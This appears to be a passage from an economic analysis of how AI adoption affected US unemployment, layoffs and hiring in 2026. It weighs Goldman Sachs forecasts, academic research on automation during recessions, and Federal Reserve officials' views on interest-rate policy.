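Goldman estimated that employers needed to add an average of 60,000 jobs a month over the year to keep unemployment steady. Its forecast that unemployment would rise by 0.2 points between January and December implies job growth about 31,000 a month below that breakeven rate, or roughly 29,000 a month. Employers added about 62,000 a month, and the true breakeven rate was probably closer to 27,000 than to 60,000. The forecast's errors on job growth and the breakeven rate were each about 33,000 jobs a month, enough to make unemployment 0.2 points lower than forecast by November.

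By this estimate, Goldman was about equally wrong about jobs and about workers. But the figure of 29,000 is inferred from the unemployment forecast. Goldman also said in its February analysis that a slight rebound would be enough to bring job growth up to breakeven, so it may have expected stronger hiring than that forecast implies. If so, more of the error came from misjudging the number of workers.

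Professional and business services, which includes consultants, accountants and programmers, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. This is some evidence against the view that AI would hold back office employment, but other office industries shrank. The information sector, which includes publishing and much of software, lost about 33,000 jobs in the three months to October, and finance lost 13,000. Health care supplied about 31,000 of the average 48,000 jobs a month that employers added in the year to September, so growth was still narrow, as Goldman had said in February. AI also created some jobs indirectly. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing, which has added more than 100,000 jobs since December 2025.

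### Few layoffs and few new hires

Unemployment also stayed low because layoffs remained at about 1% of payrolls. Lichtenberg reported that new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 189,000 a week in mid-July, the lowest since 1969. New claims were 200,000 in the first week of November, down from 228,000 a year earlier.

Large-scale layoffs caused by AI would probably show up early in the number of unemployed people who had permanently lost a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.77 million of them in June and 1.73 million in October, about a quarter of the unemployed. Most of the rest had returned to the labour force after a break, quit, finished a temporary job, been temporarily laid off or never worked before.

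Hiring was weak in September, when employers took on 5.4 million people, or 3.4% of payrolls. People with jobs were unlikely to lose them, but anyone out of work could search for a long time. In November, 28% of the unemployed had been looking for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. That share can rise without any increase in the number of long-term unemployed if other people leave unemployment. Berger points out that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less. If 1.9 million people are long-term unemployed in both years and total unemployment falls from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, their share rises from 24% to 28%.

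Still, young people and those already struggling to find work gained little from the falling unemployment rate. Unemployment among those aged 20 to 24 was 7.1% in June, 8.0% in September and 7.5% in October, while the national rate edged down. These figures are noisy, but they are more consistent with the weak entry-level hiring in the payroll data than with a general recovery.

Economists disagreed about whether this was a good labour market. According to Rainey, Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called November's report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the same report "shockingly weak".

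Pay data fit Long's explanation better than Weinberg's. Annual growth in hourly earnings slowed from 3.7% in January to 3.0% in November, below inflation of about 3.7%. Wages should have risen faster if employers had been competing for scarce workers. So demand for workers was probably weakening along with supply, and unemployment fell because supply weakened more. AI could be one reason for the weaker demand, but pay figures can't separate its effect from that of other causes.

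### Openings in occupations that were short of workers

Demand for workers can weaken without putting many people out of work if employers cancel openings they were struggling to fill. Peng and Walker made this argument about AI in their May note, which the Miami Herald described in *Goldman Sachs says AI job-loss fears are overblown*.

They used a mismatch index, which compares where the unemployed are looking with where the openings are. The standard version, due to the economists Edward Lazear and James Spletzer, has the same form as the Budget Lab's dissimilarity index:

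M = ½ × Σ |v − u|

where v is an occupation's share of all openings and u is its share of all unemployed people. An index of zero means that openings and job seekers are spread across occupations in the same way. Goldman's index had fallen since its peak in 2022 and was slightly below its level before the pandemic.

Suppose an economy has 20 unemployed office workers and 30 other unemployed people. Employers start with 60 office openings and 40 others, then cancel some of the office openings because AI can do the work:

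| | Office openings | Other openings | Mismatch index | Openings per unemployed office worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 20% | 3 |
| After employers cancel 30 | 30 | 40 | 3% | 1.5 |
| After they cancel another 15 | 15 | 40 | 13% | 0.75 |

The first 30 cancellations improve the match and still leave more office openings than office workers looking for jobs. After the next 15, there are too few office openings for these workers, and some will have to change occupation or stay unemployed. Peng and Walker also warned of this, writing that the next stage "will likely require more adaptation by the workforce".

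The Miami Herald's explanation reverses the argument at one point, saying that AI reduced openings in office jobs "already drowning in resumes", which would have raised unemployment. Peng and Walker wrote that these occupations had a labour shortage, and the article says so elsewhere.

By their figures, employers were advertising about 450,000 fewer jobs than in 2019 in the office occupations most exposed to substitution, and about 300,000 more in health care, food preparation and maintenance. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed to substitution had 12% fewer openings relative to 2019. Openings fell most steeply for computer and information workers, sales representatives and office supervisors.

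These figures also suggest that the harmless stage may have been nearly over by May. If AI had only reduced an unusual surplus of job openings from 2022, openings should have returned to about their 2019 level, but they were well below it.

It is less certain that AI reduced the openings at all. Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the New York Fed found the same relative decline in exposed occupations, but it began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Svenja Gudell, chief economist at the job site Indeed, said some of the sectors most exposed to AI were among those with the fastest job growth. Peng and Walker's mechanism is plausible, and it would work the same way if high interest rates or earlier over-hiring had cut the openings. It can help explain why unemployment didn't rise, but not why it fell, because cancelling vacancies doesn't put anyone into work.

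### How well the February forecast did

Mei got both the level and the direction of unemployment wrong. A forecast that unemployment would stay at 4.3% would have missed November's rate by 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 for Goldman's. Goldman could attribute part of its error to immigration, but its forecast depended on the number of workers as much as the number of jobs, and the bank had published estimates of both.

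The extra 0.3 points was a conditional risk, so unemployment staying below 4.8% doesn't by itself prove Mei wrong. But AI adoption did speed up during the year, and no rise in layoffs or benefit claims followed. In their outlook for 2027, Goldman's economists wrote that the year had begun with fears of an AI-driven layoff wave, "but the layoff rate instead remained historically low". Mei's baseline had never included such a wave. The economists now expect the larger effects of displacement in later years. They describe the labour market as a slightly soft form of full employment and forecast economic growth of 2.4% in 2027, with no recession.

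Peng's estimate that AI adds about 0.1 points to unemployment is a different kind of claim, because it compares the actual rate with what the rate would have been without AI. November's 4.0% is consistent with many sizes of effect:

| Points that AI added to unemployment | Rate without AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 1.0 | 3.0% |

Nobody can observe the figures in the right-hand column, so the fall in unemployment is not evidence for or against an effect of 0.1 points. An effect that small is also less than half the smallest change that the government's survey can reliably detect.

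The unemployment rate is evidence against a large AI effect. If AI had added a full percentage point, the rate without it would have been 3.0%, the lowest since the early 1950s, even though hiring was weak and pay growth was slowing. An effect of 0.3 points, or about 500,000 more unemployed people, is harder to rule out. If most of them had been laid off, the number of permanent job losers should have risen, but it stayed near 1.7 million between June and October. The layoff figures wouldn't include them, however, if most were graduates who couldn't find a first job.

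## Whether the next recession will bring the job losses

Goldman's economists think layoffs were low in 2026 because companies often wait for a recession, a broad fall in output and employment, before they replace people with technology. This explanation is consistent with their long-run forecast. If it is right, the layoffs people feared in the spring could still come.

Mericle and Mei made this argument four months before Mei's February note, writing that the full consequences of AI for the labour market "might not become apparent until a recession hits", as reported by Lichtenberg (2025) in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*. They attached the warning to a milder forecast, in which the economy grows steadily and adds few jobs.

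Briggs reached the same conclusion in the 22 October 2026 note that put displacement at up to 9% of workers. Briggs wrote that AI could make the next recession worse because companies tend to "automate work and shed labor costs when the economy starts to slow".

### Briggs's evidence

Briggs charted the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. According to Lichtenberg, the share held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered.

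The chart is better evidence of when these jobs disappeared than of why. Many machine operators made goods that American companies began to import from China in the 2000s, and the drop in 2020 began with the pandemic closures. An occupation can also regain its lost jobs without regaining its share of employment, if other occupations grow faster.

Briggs's industry figures are closer to a test. Each 1% gain in productivity usually raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when the national unemployment rate was already rising. The table applies these effects to the 1.5% annual gain that Goldman's forecast implies, and then to a slump in which companies are assumed, for illustration, to adopt AI twice as fast.

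| | Productivity gain in a year | Rise in unemployment due to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy economy | 1.5% | 0.45–0.6 points |
| Slowdown, same pace of adoption | 1.5% | 0.6–0.9 points |
| Slowdown, adoption twice as fast | 3% | 1.2–1.8 points |

If companies adopt AI at the same pace, the slowdown adds only 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate, or roughly 250,000 to 500,000 unemployed people. Unemployment rose from 5% to 10% between the end of 2007 and October 2009, so this would make such a recession only slightly worse. Briggs's account of company behaviour implies faster adoption, which would raise unemployment much more.

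Briggs also returned to the 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard. On top of the average five-year fall of 25%, employment in those occupations fell by about another 4% for every point that national unemployment rose. A three-point rise would therefore bring the loss to about 37%.

Some of that extra loss has nothing to do with automation. When unemployment rises by one point, about 1% fewer people have jobs, so the average occupation would shrink by about 1%, a quarter of the 4%. Zhao's full list of the 25 occupations also includes longshoremen, shipping clerks, order clerks and dispatchers. These workers have less to do whenever companies move fewer goods, whether or not a machine could replace them. A fairer comparison would be with jobs that are equally sensitive to recessions but not threatened by any technology.

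### Why companies might wait

Mericle and Mei cite a common explanation, that companies use recessions to reorganise and lay off people in their less productive areas. They think this is especially likely after a productivity boom, when companies may have hired too many people.

Reorganising also costs less when business is slow. Suppose an insurer could save $2.4 million a year by replacing 40 claims clerks with software, but the changeover would disrupt its business for three months. In a good year, the disruption would cost $3 million in lost sales, which the savings would cover in 15 months. In a recession, when there are fewer sales to lose, it might cost $1 million, which the savings would cover in five months.

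Managers may have other reasons to cut jobs during a recession. If the software fails, a company can rehire more easily when many people are looking for work. Layoffs attract less blame when competitors are making them too, and falling sales may force even reluctant managers to dismiss workers.

These reasons are weaker for AI than for a new production line. A company can subscribe to an AI system for a few departments and cancel if it doesn't work, so it has less to gain by waiting. It may also cut its AI budget in a recession, particularly if the projects haven't yet saved any money.

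The number of delayed layoffs also depends on how much work AI can already take over when the recession starts. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. Under Goldman's rule that each 1% gain displaces 0.5% to 0.6% of workers, that would displace 0.7% to 0.8% of workers, or about 1.1 to 1.3 million people. Even if every company delayed its layoffs until a recession and then made them all at once, a recession in the next few years would bring far fewer delayed layoffs than the 9% suggests, though one in the 2030s could bring many more.

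### The research on jobless recoveries

After the recessions that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009, American output recovered well before employment did. Economists call these jobless recoveries. Mericle and Mei use the one after 2001 as their example, because productivity kept growing quickly while the job market stayed weak.

Jaimovich and Siu (2020) connected the pattern to routine work in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. They tracked American employment by occupation and found that essentially all the loss of routine jobs happened in downturns. When they calculated what would have happened if routine jobs had rebounded as they did after earlier recessions, the jobless recoveries largely disappeared.

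The missing rebound in routine jobs is more important here than the fall. Factories and building sites have always cut jobs in recessions, so a drop alone wouldn't suggest automation. But employers used to hire many of these workers back, and by the 1990s that had changed. Technology is a plausible cause, though Jaimovich and Siu's employment figures alone can't rule out others, such as trade.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018) examined employers' behavior more directly in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* They compared online job advertisements in American cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with those in cities it hit less hard. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised their requirements for education, experience and skills more.

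The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, long after applicants had become scarcer, and the same places and firms had also invested more in equipment. Both findings suggest that employers were not simply choosier because they had more applicants. The change was strongest in routine office occupations, which are closer to the jobs that AI threatens than factory work is. This is good evidence that a recession can speed up the reorganisation of office work, but weaker evidence about job losses, because Hershbein and Kahn measured what employers asked of new recruits.

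Graetz and Michaels (2017) asked whether the same thing happened abroad. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* covers 71 recessions in 17 rich countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries. Output recovered more slowly after the later recessions, but employment didn't. Jobs recovered no more slowly in industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, than in other industries. They concluded that modern technology was probably not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States.

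German and French companies could buy the same computers and robots as American ones, so technology alone isn't enough to produce a jobless recovery. It may also take employers who can dismiss people easily, as most American ones can, in which case Goldman could still be right about the United States. Or the American recoveries may have been jobless for another reason, such as imports or weak consumer spending, which affected routine jobs most. Graetz and Michaels' result is consistent with either explanation, but it is a good reason to treat a surge in AI layoffs during a recession as possible rather than as a regular pattern.

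All three studies are also about older technology. As Barr said in February, earlier machines took over tasks for which people could write explicit rules, whereas AI learns from examples and can do some work that nobody knows how to write rules for. Many of the jobs this ability puts at risk, in law, consulting or software, have no history of disappearing in recessions.

### Whether anyone can test this before a recession

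If Goldman is right, there should be few AI layoffs while the economy is healthy. The same is true if AI has barely affected jobs, so the low layoffs of 2026 can't show which view is correct.

| What happens | If companies are waiting for a recession | If AI has little effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recession, and few layoffs | Expected | Expected |
| No recession, but exposed jobs fall sharply | Not expected | Not expected |
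| A recession, after which exposed jobs don't return | Expected | Not expected |
| A recession, after which exposed jobs return like others | Not expected | Expected |

The outcome in the second row could refute the timing part of Goldman's argument without a recession, but it would also be much worse for workers. The last two rows may take years to check because they depend on whether jobs come back.

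A partial test is possible before the next recession, because some companies have a bad year even when the economy is growing. If hard times lead employers to automate, an insurer with falling sales should cut jobs exposed to AI faster than one with rising sales and the same software available. Researchers could compare the two, much as Hershbein and Kahn compared cities. A recession in another country with similar AI use would also provide evidence, though Graetz and Michaels's work suggests that the result might not apply to the United States.

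Goldman's forecasts are not quite consistent about when the job losses will come. Briggs ties them to a downturn and gives no date. The bank's outlook for 2027 places them some time after that year but, as Lichtenberg noted, forecasts no recession. If AI layoffs rise in 2028 while the economy is still growing, the outlook will have been right, and the history Briggs relies on will have been a poor guide. If layoffs haven't risen by then, Goldman can again point to the lack of a recession. The argument is only worth much if Goldman's economists say in advance how far exposed jobs should fall in a recession and how many should return. Briggs's figures of 0.1 to 0.2 points and 4% are at least a starting point.

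### How workers displaced from exposed jobs have fared

A week after Briggs's note, on 29 October 2026, Mei published a study of people who had already lost AI-exposed jobs. Those displaced since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The jobs they found tended to be exposed to AI too, so some of them may lose their jobs again.

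The figures come from the Displaced Worker Supplement, which the government adds to its household survey every two years. It covers what happened to people after they lost a job involuntarily in the previous three years. Mei used data on more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Both groups had lost jobs, so the comparison removes the harm that any job loss does, but not other differences between the groups. It also classifies people by how exposed their old job was to AI, not by whether AI caused them to lose it. A programmer laid off because their employer had hired too many people in 2021 would count as displaced from an exposed job.

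The one-year figure needs some care because the latest supplement describes people's situation in January 2026, when hardly anyone who had lost a job in 2025 had been out of it for a full year. Mei must therefore have used later interviews, people displaced earlier or a statistical projection. The finding of a longer search is easier to accept because Kaymak also found longer searches in exposed occupations, using a different method.

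The extra delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger people. That difference may be due to chance. If the 15,000 people were spread evenly over the ten years, and a quarter of them came from exposed jobs, only about 375 would have lost an exposed job in 2025. If search times typically vary by 20 weeks from person to person, two age groups of about 190 people each could easily differ by two weeks even if age had no effect.

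The age pattern has a precedent. In Goldman's data on earlier technologies, which go back to 1979, younger, college-educated and urban workers displaced by technology lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other displaced workers. Mei suggests that workers with less time in a job have skills that transfer more easily, and calls the new result "an encouraging sign" for recent graduates. But it is encouraging only for those who had a job to lose, because the survey of displaced workers leaves out anyone who never found a first job. In the Stanford payroll data, most of the harm to young people appears to have fallen on that group.

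Losing a job has become more costly. Among people who lost a long-held full-time job between 2023 and 2025 and found another full-time job, only about 49% were earning as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. The figures cover workers of every kind, so AI can't fully explain the drop.

#### What more layoffs would do

Low hiring makes the job market more fragile than a 4.0% unemployment rate suggests. In Goldman Sachs' *There Are Growing Signs of Weakness in the US Job Market* (2025), Manuel Abecasis and Mei warned that a lasting rise in layoffs would be "particularly concerning" because unemployed people were already finding it harder than usual to get work.

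The table shows the level at which unemployment settles for different rates of losing a job (s) and finding one (f), using the earlier formula, s ÷ (s + f).

| Share of the unemployed who find work each month | 1% of workers lose or leave a job each month | 1.5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 22% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 6.3% | 9.1% |

If more people lose their jobs while hiring stays the same, unemployment rises by about two points. If hiring also falls, as it does in most recessions, unemployment more than doubles. Employers could make a recession worse just by using AI to avoid rehiring afterwards, even if they didn't lay off unusually many people because of AI. From the outside, this would look the same as a jobless recovery.

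### What the Federal Reserve could do

The Federal Reserve usually responds to a recession by cutting interest rates to encourage spending. Briggs said in March that the Fed might also cut rates if AI job losses came earlier than expected.

Some Fed policymakers doubt that rate cuts would work well against unemployment caused by automation. On 24 February 2026, the day of Mei's note, Fed governor Lisa Cook told a conference that cuts might not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) said that unemployment can rise during a productivity boom even while the economy is growing strongly, so the rise may not mean that there is unused capacity for extra spending to use.

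Suppose AI replaces bill collectors while hospitals and building firms are short of staff. Lower interest rates increase spending on houses and much else, but a bill collector can't become an electrician in a few weeks. Builders have to compete for existing electricians, so wages and prices rise while the bill collector is still looking for work. Cook thinks education and training policies may suit this problem better than interest rates.

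A week earlier, Barr had made a similar distinction, saying that the Fed can address cyclical unemployment, which comes from a temporary fall in spending, but not structural unemployment, which comes from lasting changes in the work that employers need. He added that policymakers might find it hard to tell the two apart at the time. Data on job openings would help somewhat. Weak spending would be the more likely cause if openings fell in nearly every occupation, and automation would be more likely if they fell in offices exposed to AI but stayed high in hospitals.

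But the distinction matters less if Briggs's main finding is right and automation does limited damage in a healthy economy but more in a weak one. A rate cut that shortened a recession would then also reduce the number of jobs companies automated during it, even though the Fed can't change what AI can do. Displaced workers would also find new jobs faster if other employers were hiring. Cook's warning applies best when unemployment rises during a boom, rather than in the slump Briggs describes.

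The recovery after 2001 suggests that rate cuts have limits even in a slump. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% at the start of that year to 1% by June 2003, and unemployment was still rising at that point. Nobody knows how much higher unemployment would have risen without the cuts.

#### How much room there is to cut

Inflation is the more immediate obstacle to rate cuts. In July, Cook (2026) said in *Economic outlook* that the risks from high inflation concerned her more than those to employment. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that, by mid-November, many members of the Fed's rate-setting committee had signalled support for further rate increases. Either unemployment would have to rise clearly or inflation would have to fall before the Fed made the cuts that Briggs imagined in March.

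The Fed's policymakers also disagree about what AI does to interest rates in the long run. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower rates. Barr expects companies to borrow heavily to invest in AI, which pushes rates up. InvestmentNews' *Fed's Barr signals patience on rates* (2026) summarised his view as a caution that AI would not justify lower rates. Cook thinks the investment boom may have raised the neutral rate, the level that keeps employment high without causing inflation, but that this rate could fall again later. These positions could all be right at different times, because companies have to pay for data centres now, while most of the productivity gain is still to come.

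In San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh described three ways AI might affect the economy. In the best case, growth stays high and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) also reports another of his scenarios, Cook's problem case, in which growth is still strong but automation pushes unemployment above the level the Fed considers full employment. Warsh called the scenarios illustrations, not forecasts, and didn't say what the Fed would do about interest rates in any of them.

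### A downturn that begins with AI

Warsh's third case was a recession that AI itself starts. He said that after heavy investment and large gains in share prices, "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", which would slow the economy and raise unemployment.

According to Zhao, Goldman estimated in the October note that businesses and other users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits that investors seemed to expect, judging by share prices. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If the demand doesn't appear, he said, the main danger will shift from the job market to the financial system, as it did after the nineteenth-century railway boom.

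Builders would be among the first to lose work. If all 319,000 extra construction jobs that Goldman attributes to data centres disappeared, and none of those workers found another job, unemployment would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. Falling share prices would probably do more harm, because wealthy households would spend less and companies would find it harder to raise money.

The effect on office workers would depend on why investment fell. If AI had disappointed its users, companies would have less reason to replace people with it, and jobs in marketing or customer service might be safer than before. Barr describes a similar outcome, in which AI becomes a useful tool like email or a search engine.

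If AI worked well but its suppliers had built too many data centres, the outcome could be much worse for these workers. Telecommunications companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable before 2001. Many of them failed, but the cables remained and data became cheap to send. A surplus of data centres could likewise make AI cheaper just as falling sales forced companies to cut costs. Mericle and Mei chose the recovery after 2001, which had fast productivity growth and few new jobs, as their precedent.

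The Fed would have an easier decision in this kind of recession than in the boom that worries Cook. Spending would be falling, which rate cuts are meant to counter. Many Fed policymakers also blame data-centre construction for part of the recent rise in inflation, as Rugaber reported, so a collapse in construction would remove one of their reasons for keeping rates high.
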